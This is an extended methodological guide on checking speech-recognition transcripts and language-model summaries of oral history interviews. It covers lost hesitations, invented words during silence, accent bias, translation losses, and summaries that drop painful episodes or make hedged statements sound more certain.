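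An archive that already has good cleaned transcripts might not need to transcribe its recordings from scratch. Wagner and colleagues also trained their model to take a recording together with its cleaned transcript and add the missing disfluencies. On meeting excerpts with unusual technical words, the model reproduced 96.1% of those words when it had the cleaned transcript, compared with 6.8% from the recording alone. It copies the rare words from the transcript, so it would probably copy the transcript's mistakes too.

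The evidence is mixed on whether verbatim output reduces accuracy on the other words. Lin and colleagues trained a version of Whisper on learners' English with the fillers either removed, replaced by a "#", or written as "um" and "uh". Excluding fillers from the scoring, the version trained with written fillers had the lowest error rate, 5.5%, compared with 6.2% when they were removed and 7.2% with the "#". In the German interviews, however, CrisperWhisper 2 got at least 12.8% of the other words wrong, while WhisperX, a program that runs ordinary Whisper on short segments, got 8.0% wrong. AssemblyAI also warns that prompting for every speech pattern makes it more likely that background noise and other people's talk will be transcribed. A project with the resources could make two transcripts, an accurate cleaned one for reading and searching and a verbatim one for studying hesitation.

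### How word error rate hides the loss

As a formula, the word error rate is (S + D + I) / N: substitutions, deletions and insertions, divided by the number of words in the reference. Suppose a witness says "I um I don't I didn't see him", and the recogniser writes "I didn't see him". Lined up against a verbatim reference, the output looks like this:

| Reference | I | um | I | don't | I | didn't | see | him |
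|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | – | – | – | – | I | didn't | see | him |

Four of the eight words are missing, so the error rate is 4/8, or 50%. If the person who made the reference had also left out those four words, the reference would be "I didn't see him" and the error rate would be 0%, with the same recording and the same output. The witness may have been about to say "I don't know" or "I don't want to say", but nobody could tell from the perfect score that she began a different answer.

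Scoring against a cleaned reference even penalises the better transcript. If a second recogniser writes down all eight words correctly, the four that the reference leaves out count as insertions. The error rate is then four insertions divided by the four words in the reference, or 100%.

Transcription style affects published scores too. In their 2026 paper, Wagner and colleagues compared verbatim and cleaned references for the same recordings. On a standard set of meetings, the two references differed by 12.1%, although they had the same underlying content. About 60% of Whisper's reported error on those meetings came from the difference in style. Matching the reference's style must therefore account for a good deal of CrisperWhisper's improvement from 16.8% to 9.7% on recordings from the same collection.

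Some evaluations, including the one Lin and colleagues entered, delete fillers from both texts before scoring, so a recogniser that drops every "um" gets the same score as one that keeps them all. Counting the fillers has little effect on the score, because there are so few of them. In the German interviews they made up 2.5% of the words, so losing all of them would add only 2.5 percentage points to the error rate. With fillers counted, WhisperX had an error rate of 10.0% and CrisperWhisper 2 had 15.5% at best. A researcher studying hesitation who relied on error rate would choose WhisperX, even though it kept at most 30% of the filled pauses. Counting disfluencies separately is the only way to avoid that mistake.

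### Finding deleted hesitation in the timestamps

*Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (Kumar, Mishra and Lone, 2026) reports the problem in a collection made for studying hesitancy. In its 1,427 short video answers, 300 people talk about their habits, and each answer is labelled for whether the speaker seemed ambivalent or hesitant. Only 7% of the Whisper transcripts contained any filler words. Some of the answers may really have had none, so this figure doesn't measure how many fillers Whisper lost. But 20 of McGuire's 22 learners said "um" or "uh" at least once, in stories that averaged little more than a minute. Learners may hesitate more than most people, but it would still be surprising if 93% of these answers had no fillers.

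Whisper gives a start and end time for each chunk of text. When it deletes an "um" between two chunks, the time the "um" took remains as a gap. Kumar and colleagues calculated sixteen measures from these times, including the number and length of the gaps relative to the amount of speech, and the gap just before a contrasting word such as "but". An "um" deleted from the middle of a chunk leaves no gap, but the chunk has fewer words per second than its neighbours, so they measured that as well.

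The factory interview can serve as an example, with invented times. The researcher's question about the back door ends at 61.0 seconds, and the recogniser has dropped the withdrawn accusation and the word "well".

| Text | Start | End | Gap before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I didn't see him lock it." | 65.2 s | 66.7 s | 4.2 s |
| "It was shut." | 66.9 s | 67.7 s | 0.2 s |
| "It was usually shut." | 72.0 s | 73.5 s | 4.3 s |

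On the page, the narrator gives three brisk statements, but the two gaps total 8.7 seconds, more than twice the 3.8 seconds her text covers. A researcher who sorted the interview's gaps by length would find these two first.

However, the times don't show what filled the two gaps, which are almost the same length. During the first, the narrator was saying, "The foreman, um, I think he locked... no." During the second, she was silent for four seconds and then said "well". A voice activity detector, which marks where somebody is speaking, could distinguish the two, and Wagner and colleagues describe an earlier system that used one to look for fillers in untranscribed stretches. The detector wouldn't show why she was silent, so someone has to listen.

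The timestamps also contain errors. Whisper's chunk times restart from zero every 30 seconds, so Kumar and colleagues ignored any gap where the time went backwards. Times for single words are worse. Whisper usually stores the space before a word as part of that word, so a pause can be counted as part of the next word and leave no gap. Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that Whisper's word boundaries were off by an average of 0.2 seconds on read speech and nearly 0.6 seconds on disfluent speech, which is often longer than an "um". CrisperWhisper's word times are more accurate, but it is designed to split the first 160 milliseconds of any pause between the words on either side. Timestamps are therefore useful for finding silences of a second or more, but unreliable for counting "um"s.

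Kumar and colleagues hoped the gaps would help a program recognise hesitant answers. On a scale where guessing would score 0.61 and a perfect ranking 1, the gaps alone scored 0.718, while the words of the cleaned transcripts scored 0.811. Adding the gap measures to a system that already combined six models didn't improve its final score, so the researchers left them out. These results come from one collection of short answers. They are a reasonable basis for using gaps to decide where to listen, but not for labelling a narrator as hesitant.

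### Checking a sample by hand

The published figures vary so much between recordings that a project needs to measure its own. The check takes a few days' work, mostly listening.

**It is best to draw the segments at random**, by dividing the interviews into one-minute segments and letting a random number generator choose. If the project compares groups, each group should contribute the same number of minutes, since a simple draw may contain hardly anyone from a small group. McGuire's recordings suggest that half an hour of speech contains plenty of fillers but only about 60 revisions. If the transcript keeps 30 of 60 revisions, the estimated share kept is 50%, give or take about 13 percentage points. If it keeps 15 of 30, the margin is about 18 points.

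Those margins are a little too narrow, because one speaker's restarts tend to resemble each other. Schrottenbacher and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole interviews. A program randomly draws as many interviews as the sample has, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. It does this a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results gives the margin.

**The team should transcribe them verbatim, from the sound alone.** Correcting the automatic draft is quicker, but people tend to hear what they have just read in it. In the German project, two of the five people who corrected drafts changed noticeably less than the others, and only one person corrected each recording, so nobody could measure how far they would have agreed. It is worth having a second person transcribe some of the same minutes. The team should decide beforehand what counts as a restart and how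 long a pause must last to count as long, for which one second is a convenient threshold.

A reviewer can count what the automatic transcript kept by looking for each filler, restart and long pause in its proper place. If only totals are compared, false "um"s can offset missing ones, as in McGuire's table. Few automatic transcripts mark pauses, so a long pause can count as kept if the timestamps show a gap there of roughly the right length. One-word answers are worth counting separately, because every system that Schrottenbacher and colleagues tested missed at least 13% of the one-word lines, mostly "yes", "no" or a number on a rating scale.

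Error rates should be compared speaker by speaker, because an average for the whole project can hide large differences. The thirteen men in Wormald and Harrington's study all had good recordings, yet their word error rates ranged from 3% to 32%. The number of disfluencies didn't predict the error rate. Adeep had the most, 111 in five minutes, but most were filled pauses and his transcript was about average. Matthew had the second most, largely repeated or broken-off words, and his transcript was by far the worst. Halim had about as many repeated or broken-off words as Matthew, but his transcript wasn't among the three poor ones. Wormald and Harrington think Matthew's fast, slack articulation made the difference.

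Transcription can also create a false difference between groups if it removes more fillers from one group's speech than from the other's. Suppose two groups of survivors both say three fillers per hundred words, and the transcripts keep 80% of the first group's fillers and 40% of the second's. The transcripts will show 2.4 fillers per hundred words for the first group and 1.2 for the second, and a researcher would conclude that the first group was twice as hesitant.

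**Whether the transcript is good enough depends on the question.** If the researcher wants to find every interview that mentions the back door, losing most of the "um"s hardly matters. A comparison of how often people hesitate could still be valid with 30% of fillers missing, provided that the loss is about the same for everyone. For a study of what the survivors were willing to say about the foreman, percentages aren't enough. Somebody should read every lost restart in the sample and judge whether it changes what the narrator said. Even two or three that do would be a reason to go back to the recordings.

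If the transcript fails the check, the project can change the setting or the model and transcribe again. It should then repeat the check on fresh segments, because a setting or model chosen for its results on the first segments will look better on those than on others.

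## Checking the transcript for invented and misheard words

A recogniser can also fill a silence with words. The factory narrator's four-second pause would then leave no gap in the timestamps, and the invented sentence would probably be grammatical and might fit the subject. Misheard words are just as hard to spot on the page, and they are far more common in transcripts of some groups of speakers than others.

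### How silence becomes a sentence

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains why Whisper invents words when nobody is speaking. One part of the network encodes the audio, and a second part, which works like a language model, writes the text. When the audio contains only a fan or distant traffic, the second part writes likely wording, as it does when a word is unclear. One recurring invention is "thank you for watching", the standard ending of an online video. To leave the passage blank, the model would have to stop before writing anything, which it does badly.

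*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was the first large outside test. The researchers took nearly 40 hours of interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through OpenAI's Whisper service twice in spring 2023. Invented words tended to change between runs, so the researchers looked for segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the real speech, then checked those by hand.

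The researchers confirmed inventions in 187 segments, or 1.4%. In one, the speaker said that somebody had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". The researchers judged 38% of the transcripts with inventions harmful because they contained violence, made-up names, relationships or illnesses, or false signs of authority such as a web address. The true rate of invention was probably higher, since this method misses any invention that was the same in both runs.

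Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from other speakers. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that pauses explain much of the difference. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the other speakers. The evidence for pauses is weaker within each group. Among speakers with aphasia, segments with inventions were 42.4% voiceless, compared with 40.6% for segments without them. The researchers' statistical model, which also accounts for the number of words and the speaker's background, implies that increasing the voiceless share from 15% to 41% raises the odds of an invention by about 28%. This effect is modest, but it could make inventions more likely when people describe the worst things that happened to them, because they often pause longest then.

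### What has improved since 2023

In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments through Whisper again, and only 12 still produced invented text. They found none in recognisers from five other companies and concluded that the problem was currently specific to OpenAI. But they had selected these segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favoured its competitors.

In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) found that all seven recognisers they tested, including three from NVIDIA, invented text. Annotators listened to 3,611 clips of company earnings calls and marked any text that didn't correspond to the sound. Each recogniser invented something in 21% to 44% of the clips. Those rates don't apply to everyday use, because the researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed. On average, the ten phrases a recogniser invented most often made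 up 55% of its inventions, and common ones included "you", "thank you", "okay" and "yes". If a researcher asks whether the foreman had a key and the narrator says nothing, an invented "Yes" in the transcript could easily pass for a real answer.

Speech recognisers still produce words from recordings that contain no speech. Zolkepli ran Whisper large-v3, which many people still use, on 42 clips of an empty room's background noise, and it produced words for 26 of them. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three recognisers with newer designs, including Qwen3-ASR, also produced text for 25–29% of noise-only files, while the system built for the study did so for 4.5%.

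How often a transcript contains invented words depends a lot on the recording. Zolkepli searched several collections for two obvious signs of failure: words where a detector found no speech, and the same token repeated six or more times in a row. Whisper's transcripts had one of these signs in 2.94% of clips from meetings recorded with distant microphones, but in only 0.05% of clips from parliamentary speeches. An interview recorded at a kitchen table is probably more like the meetings.

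The usual remedies can delete real speech. A common one is to run a voice activity detector before the recogniser and discard whatever it classes as silence. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) found that doing this with Whisper raised its word error rate on whispered speech from 10.1% to 51.4%. The paper also tested eleven current systems without the filter. Zoom's recogniser and two from AssemblyAI left out 26–28% of whispered words, while seven others left out at most 3%. Only one person read these messages, but a second test with 107 speakers also showed large losses in some systems and almost none in others. Such losses might have removed much of the testimony of the woman in Laub's account, who was almost whispering before she described the uprising at Auschwitz.

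Training a recogniser to stay silent can also make it miss real speech. A Malay version of Whisper trained partly on noise wrote words for only 7 of Zolkepli's 42 clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of short phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, compared with 69.8% for the standard model. Zolkepli got better results by adding training examples in which a voice says the phrases Whisper tends to invent. The best model trained this way wrote words for one of the 42 clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases, although its accuracy in other languages fell somewhat.

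### Unequal errors by accent and dialect

In 2020, a team also led by Koenecke tested five commercial recognisers on more than 2,000 matched utterances by Black and white Americans. The word error rate was roughly twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers. According to *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026), the gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, which pointed to pronunciation as the main cause.

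Mojarad and Tang tested whether grammar also affects transcription errors by running five recognisers on 10,036 utterances from interviews with 223 African American speakers. Some utterances left out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", and some shortened a final pair of consonants, so that "test" sounded like "tes'". Leaving out the verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance more than shortening the consonants did, which mainly affected the shortened word. Larger or better-trained versions of the same recogniser made fewer errors overall but didn't consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

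A newer model may therefore make fewer errors for everyone and still leave a gap between groups of speakers. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. In each set, it measured the gap between a standard accent and the accent with the most errors. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two sets. With 16 recognisers, the study could have missed a slow improvement, but it also found sharp setbacks. For one accent, the word error rate rose by 65 percentage points between one recogniser and a later one from a different company. An archive that changes its software should repeat its checks for every group of speakers, even if the new product has a better average score.

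### When a correction changes what happened

An error rate doesn't show which errors matter. Simmons, Hamilton and colleagues (2025), in *A Meeting of Two Worlds*, worked on this problem with the Joel Buchanan Archive, a collection of more than 700 interviews at the University of Florida, mostly with Black elders. They marked seven grammatical features of African American Language in 220 interviews and wrote transcription rules against "translating" these features into standard English. The table lists six of the seven, with typical corrections.

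| Feature | What the narrator says | Corrected version | What the correction changes | Uses in 220 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No "is" or "are" | "They walking too fast" | "They are walking too fast" | The narrator's way of speaking | 2,674 |
| Multiple negatives | "They won't let me walk nowhere" | "They won't let me walk anywhere" | The narrator's way of speaking | 1,289 |
| "It" for "there" | "It was so many of us today" | "There were so many of us today" | The narrator's way of speaking | 560 |
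| "Done" | "I done pushed it" | "I pushed it" | The stress on the action being complete | 176 |
| Habitual "be" | "I be in my office by 7:30" | "I am in my office by 7:30" | It no longer clearly happens regularly | 118 |
| Stressed "been" | "She been running" | "She has been running" | It no longer began long ago | 82 |

The last two corrections can change the facts. A factory worker who says "The foreman be locking that door" means that the foreman locks it regularly. If the transcript changes this to "The foreman is locking that door", it describes one occasion, and a fire investigator could mistake a regular practice for a single act.

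The archive's human transcribers had already made some such changes, including "it was" to "there were". Some oral history programmes encourage them, and one guide says a transcript shouldn't embarrass the narrator. Narrators sometimes ask for more polished wording, and the Florida programme agrees. Simmons and colleagues counted how often narrators used each feature, not how often transcripts altered it, so the table can't be used to calculate an error rate.

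Mojarad and Tang cite earlier work in which two recognisers made more errors on habitual "be" and the words around it than on other uses of "be". In an example from that work, a recogniser may turn "be comin'" into "became", which changes something that happens regularly into a single past event.

### Mixed languages and machine translation

Wong, Wong She and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research*, tested Whisper on interviews with Chinese New Zealanders who mix English, Cantonese and the related Taishanese. In one passage, a man says "go to hell" in Cantonese and then in Taishanese. Two versions of Whisper, with the language set to English, transcribed this as "New Zealand or New Zealand". In another passage, he explains that his parents used different words for "bowl". Whisper wrote both words as "Wan" and the English word as "bull",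 so the transcript doesn't show the difference he was describing.

The best version had a word error rate of 12.1% on a nine-minute test passage, though it identified the main language as Māori. The rate was low because most of the words were English, so it is little evidence of how well the version transcribed Cantonese and Taishanese, the languages this project is trying to preserve.

The software's language setting can greatly affect how much bilingual speech is lost. Mansoor and colleagues joined clips in two languages and counted a language as lost if fewer than 20% of its words appeared in the transcript. When they selected only English, Google's Gemini, Deepgram and their own installation of Whisper lost the other language in 86–99% of recordings. Selecting both languages reduced this to 33–46%. Some recognisers translate speech into English instead of transcribing it, so a missing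 passage may appear as fluent English.

Many projects translate whole interviews by machine so that analysts who don't know the language can code them. The program translates the transcript, so the translation contains the transcript's errors as well as new ones. Suppose the factory narrator speaks Turkish and says *Kapıyı kilitlemiş*, with the verb ending for things she didn't witness. A program may translate this as "He locked the door," which omits that she didn't witness it and specifies a man. The Turkish verb doesn't indicate whether a man or a woman locked the door, but readers will take "he" to be the foreman if she has just mentioned him.

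Some teams check a translation by having a program translate it back into the original language. This can expose a change, but the program may also choose a likely wording that happens to match the original, which hides the loss. With a Turkish interview, someone who reads Turkish has to compare the two versions anyway, and that person could do more good by comparing the English with the recording.

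It is best to check the Turkish transcript against the audio before checking the translation against the transcript, so that the team knows which step to fix. Whisper can also translate speech directly into English, which leaves no Turkish transcript to check. A bilingual analyst could also code several interviews from the original while a colleague codes the translations. Where their codes differ, they can check whether the translation caused the difference. This advice is based on how languages differ, not on measured error rates, so a project should expect to measure its own rate from the sample.

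### Listening to a sample

This check can reuse the random one-minute segments from the previous section's hesitation check, but it needs more of them because invented words are much rarer than "um"s.

The team should divide the speakers into groups whose error rates may differ, for example by dialect, first language or speech disorder, and draw the same number of segments at random from each. To estimate the rate for the whole collection, it must weight each group's error rate by that group's share of the audio. If one group supplies 80% of the audio and has serious errors in 1% of segments, and the other supplies 20% and has them in 6%, the overall rate is 2%, not the simple average of 3.5%.

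A second list should cover the passages around long silences. Timestamps alone won't find them all, because invented words can fill the gap. A voice activity detector can mark places where the transcript has words but the recording seems to have no speech. The team uses these marks only to choose where to listen, not to delete anything. The team can also transcribe the recordings twice, preferably with two unrelated recognisers, and listen wherever the results differ by several words. Agreement on a short answer such as "yes" is weak evidence that someone said it, because different recognisers invent many of the same phrases. The team must leave the results from this list out of the error rate, because it chose these passages for their higher risk of errors.

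Listeners should play each segment once without the transcript and then again while following the text. They also need to know the narrator's variety of English. At Simmons and colleagues' university, students marked features of African American Language after a one-hour lecture, and those who spoke other varieties often failed to notice when "is" or "are" was absent.

For every error, the listener records the time, the spoken words, the transcript's words and whether the difference changes the meaning. A workable test is whether a reader would draw a different conclusion about what happened, who did it, when, or how sure the narrator was. Transcribing "didn't" as "did" or inventing a "yes" is a serious error. Transcribing "for long time" as "for a long time" usually isn't, unless the project is about language. A second person should judge the doubtful cases without seeing the first person's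 answer.

Software can't yet replace human checking. The best detector that Barański and colleagues tested on Whisper large-v3 caught 58.5% of the transcripts that contained invented text, and almost half of the transcripts it flagged contained none. Two language models did worse, even with the correct text for comparison.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the team listens to 100 random segments and finds no serious errors. If the true share of segments with a serious error is *p*, the chance of drawing *n* clean segments in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest plausible *p* is the one that would make such a clean run happen only 5% of the time:

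(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 3% if 100 segments are all clean, and below about 1% if 300 are.

An archive of 1,000 two-hour interviews contains 120,000 one-minute segments, so even a 3% rate of serious errors would affect 3,600 of them. A sample of 100 segments could also miss the inventions reported in *Careless Whisper*. They occurred in 1.4% of segments, so about one such sample in four would contain none. Harmful inventions occurred in roughly 0.5% of segments, so about 60% of samples would contain none of these.

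Each group has its own limit. If the 100 clean segments include only 20 from speakers with aphasia, the serious error rate for those speakers could still be as high as about 14% (the shortcut, which is less exact for small samples, gives 15%). If the team finds one serious error in 100 segments, the rule no longer applies, and the upper limit rises to about 4.7%. The calculation also assumes the segments are independent, so a hundred minutes from five interviews give weaker evidence than a hundred minutes from fifty.

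A low error rate doesn't guarantee that any particular sentence is right. If a finding depends on the narrator saying "I didn't see him lock it", somebody has to listen to that part of the recording.

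## Checking summaries for missing episodes and added certainty

A summary of a perfect transcript can still misrepresent the narrator, because it leaves out most of the testimony. Jan Burzlaff, a historian at Cornell University, tested ChatGPT on five testimonies that Holocaust survivors recorded in 1995 in La Paz, Kraków and Connecticut, and wrote about the results in *Rethinking History* in 2025. One survivor, Luisa D., fled into the Polish forests in 1942, aged seven. When she was desperately thirsty, her mother cut her own finger with a stone and wet the child's lips with the blood. ScienceBlog's *Why ChatGPT Can't Handle Holocaust Stories* reports that ChatGPT's summary omitted this episode.

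The case shows that a fluent summary can leave out what many people would remember longest from a testimony, with no sign that anything is missing. In the publisher's press release, Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*, Burzlaff argues that this omission alone proves the need for human historians, and that AI will distort subtler histories too. One omission can't support such broad conclusions. Neither the release nor ScienceBlog's article gives the version of ChatGPT, the prompt or the length of the summary, and neither mentions a human summary for comparison. A historian limited to 50 words might also have left out the finger, but the omission would be much harder to defend in a 500-word summary.

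Some of Burzlaff's other complaints are harder to test. Samuel W. remembered a German officer in a concentration camp praising him for taking 25 lashes without a groan. ScienceBlog reports that ChatGPT could handle the facts but missed the psychological complexity. Anyone can check whether a summary mentions the officer's praise, but two historians might disagree about whether it does justice to a man who recalls that praise without visible emotion.

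*The gap between facts and understanding* (Burzlaff, 2026) gives a clearer example of misinterpretation, from a course in which students watch a testimony before running its transcript through an AI tool. A survivor described a reunion with her brother in Auschwitz, which the tool interpreted as a comfort. A student who had watched the video knew that the survivor had seen him on his way to the gas chambers. Burzlaff doesn't say whether the transcript contained that fact, so the tool may have missed it, or the error may have been impossible to correct from the text alone. He also credits the tool with detecting that another survivor kept saying "no question about it" at moments of intense recall, a habit that a listener might sense without being able to name.

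### A lean towards good news

Reading comfort into that reunion may be part of a wider tendency to make accounts more positive. In *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis*, Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to analyse 167 interviews about diabetes care at 12 American community health centres. They noticed that its answers emphasised what the centres were doing and underreported the difficulties, which they called a positivity bias. They didn't count how often this happened.

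To correct this, they paired each question with another about problems on the same subject. A team studying the factory fire could ask what helped the workers escape and, separately, what got in their way. The extra question might overcorrect, though. When a centre's interviews contained little on a subject, the model treated loosely related passages as relevant, so a question about obstacles could turn up obstacles that hardly existed.

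*Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) studies model summaries of life stories told by 154 Americans, and prints a model's summary of one woman's story beside a person's. The person's summary includes two brothers with severe health problems, parents who struggled for money, a first job she felt too overwhelmed to take, and a break-up with her future husband. The summary by a small Llama model leaves all of these out. It describes a "happy and relatively simple childhood" and a top performer at work, and lists themes including gratitude, resilience and contentment. The human summary is much longer, which explains some of the omissions, but not why so many of the missing details are unhappy ones.

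Other distortions in the study made accounts more negative. One man described early success at school and then an addiction connected with his family, but a model summarized his whole life as revolving around addiction. A Black interviewee recalled growing up with few positive encounters with white people, which a model turned into "hatred for white people".

*AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026), from a UCLA laboratory, reports an optimism bias in language models. When the models wrote about the Holocaust, they tended to recast atrocities as stories of redemption with a moral lesson. They were writing from their training rather than summarising testimony, so this is weaker evidence about summaries. It does suggest the kind of wording a model may fall back on when a testimony is bleak or unresolved.

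### How a rewrite becomes surer than its source

A missing hedge is harder to notice than a missing episode. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models change the certainty of a statement when rewriting it. They tested scientific and medical text, not interviews, so their percentages don't apply to testimony.

If *c* is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the change in a rewrite is

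δ = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(original)

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ isn't zero. It counts changes in both directions, so a rate of 40% could be all inflation, all added doubt, or a mixture.

Nobody can reliably judge *c* from a single sentence, so Belem and colleagues compared sentences in pairs. They gave GPT-5.4-mini the original and the rewrite, labelled only "Text A" and "Text B", and had it rate on a five-point scale which one communicated the main finding with greater certainty. They then repeated the comparison with the order reversed, because models can favour whichever text comes first. If the two ratings favoured the same text but differed in strength, the researchers kept the milder one. If the ratings favoured different texts, they counted the pair as a tie.

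To check this method, 129 people judged 240 of the pairs in the same way. They agreed only weakly, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4-mini's answers correlated with the average human judgement at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the typical individual's. The model is therefore at least as good a judge of certainty as a person picked at random. Neither is very dependable on a single sentence, but a consistent lean towards more or less certainty will show over hundreds of sentences.

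Five models rewrote 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The researchers chose half of the radiology sentences because they contained a hedge or similar marker. The table gives the share of rewrites that changed the certainty.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as newspaper copy | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
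| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

The highest rates of changed certainty, around 75%, came from asking models for a *New York Times* style, which led some to write that scientists had "discovered" something. By the same measure, human journalists changed the certainty of these findings 23.9% of the time, although they worked under different conditions.

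Most models increased certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they reduced it. For example, one of Qwen3's paraphrases gave a lung disease as the explanation when the radiologist had offered it only as a possible one. But GPT-5.4-nano and Llama were roughly balanced on the scientific findings, and on radiology Llama added doubt more often than it removed it.

The models distorted hedged sentences most. When a scientific finding expressed low certainty, every model except GPT-5.4-nano made it sound more certain in 50–75% of cases. The factory narrator's statements with "usually" and "I think" are at the same risk, as is much of what any careful witness says.

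Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times. In the scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. In the radiology sentences, Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% surer than the original after one round and 40% after five. In many projects, a model similarly summarises each interview, then summarises the summaries for each group, then drafts a report. It would be safer to write each stage from the transcripts, or at least to check the final wording against them.

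Using a bigger model or a lower temperature doesn't reliably reduce distortion. Claude Opus 4.7 still changed the certainty of 55.7% of the newspaper-style rewrites, the full-size GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than the nano version, and setting the temperature to zero increased distortion in every model. Instructions help somewhat. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in newspaper copy. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases about equally common. That helps a study that averages over hundreds of interviews, since the errors may partly cancel, but it does little for an individual narrator whose "maybe" has been removed.

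In whole documents, models changed certainty less often, but the changes were often more skewed toward increases. In 500 academic abstracts, models changed the certainty of 15–25% of the claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In full radiology reports, only 2–5% of sentences changed in certainty. Belem and colleagues treat these results as preliminary because they hadn't validated this version of the measure against human judges.

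### What happens to spoken hedges

People hedge differently in speech than in scientific writing. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, used a small model, Qwen2, to summarise the transcripts of 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health. Conversational hedges such as *tabun* ("maybe") and *kamo* ("might") fell from roughly five per hundred words to about one. Formal hedges such as *kanōsei* ("possibility") became more common, but the increase was much smaller than the drop in conversational ones. Emotion words also fell, from 4.4 to 3.5 per hundred.

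Words that express certainty also became rarer, but this is compatible with certainty inflation because a speaker can sound sure without them. "He locked it" contains no such word, yet it is surer than "maybe he locked it". Wake and colleagues counted words and didn't compare individual statements, so their study can't show how many claims became more certain. Some of the lost hedging words probably expressed little doubt, since the study's list includes *nanka* ("kind of"), which Japanese speakers also use as a filler.

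The researchers then asked another model to sort the videos into medically sound and misleading. It labelled 32 of the 64 misleading videos as sound when given summaries, compared with 1 when given full transcripts. It also recognised 8 of the 10 sound videos from summaries, compared with 4 from transcripts, so the summaries seem to have made both kinds of video look more medically sound. Wake and colleagues suggest that the summaries turned rambling talk into something more coherent and authoritative. It is unknown whether human readers would be misled to the same extent.

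Instead of summarizing, a model can copy out the relevant sentences unchanged. In the same study, this had no clear effect on the rate of hedges, but in eight videos that a researcher checked by hand, the model picked out only 192 of 845 relevant sentences. Extracts can therefore keep the narrator's doubts but leave out people and events.

### Testing one summary in four ways

Suppose a model produces this 50-word summary of the factory interview, here with some more invented episodes:

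> She joined the factory at sixteen and learned her trade from an older machinist. In the November fire, the back door was locked, and she escaped through a window. She later opened a dressmaking shop. She still meets the other survivors every year and calls them "my second family".

To check a summary for missing episodes, someone who has heard the recording lists each episode of the interview on its own line and marks those whose omission would be a serious loss. They must do this before reading the summary, because its selection of episodes may otherwise start to seem natural.

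| Episode | Serious loss? | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Starts work at sixteen; an older machinist teaches her | No | Yes |
| Asks for a fire drill, and the foreman laughs at her | Yes | No |
| Finds the back door shut; starts to accuse the foreman and stops | Yes | Only the door |
| Loses hold of her cousin's hand on the stairs | Yes | No |
| Climbs out of a window | No | Yes |
| The foreman visits her in hospital and asks what she remembers | Yes | No |
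| Opens a dressmaking shop | No | Yes |
| Meets other survivors every year | No | Yes |

The 50-word summary keeps four of the eight episodes in full, but they are the four that the listener was willing to lose. Together they make a story about a woman who learns a trade, survives and does well. To test whether the word limit caused the omissions, someone who has heard the recording can write another 50-word summary, and a colleague can score both against the list without knowing who or what wrote them. If the human summary also leaves out the cousin, the limit is probably too tight.

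A model's summary also varies from one run to the next, which is why Subbiah and colleagues generated several for each interview. The cousin may be missing from one summary in five by chance, but if she is missing from all five, running the model again won't help, and the team needs a different prompt, a longer summary or a person to write it.

Subbiah and colleagues also have a way of checking whether summaries mute some groups more than others. If *t* is the share of emotional words in an interview and *s* is their average share in its summaries, the relative change is

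2(*s* − *t*) / (*s* + *t*)

Suppose 3% of an interview's words are emotional but only 1% of the words in its summaries are. The result is 2 × (1 − 3) / (1 + 3), or −1. An average of −1 for men and −0.3 for women would mean that the summaries toned down men's feelings more than women's. Word counts miss irony and context, so a gap like this is a reason to read those summaries closely. In the study, three psychology students read eight interviews in full and then answered questions about the summaries.

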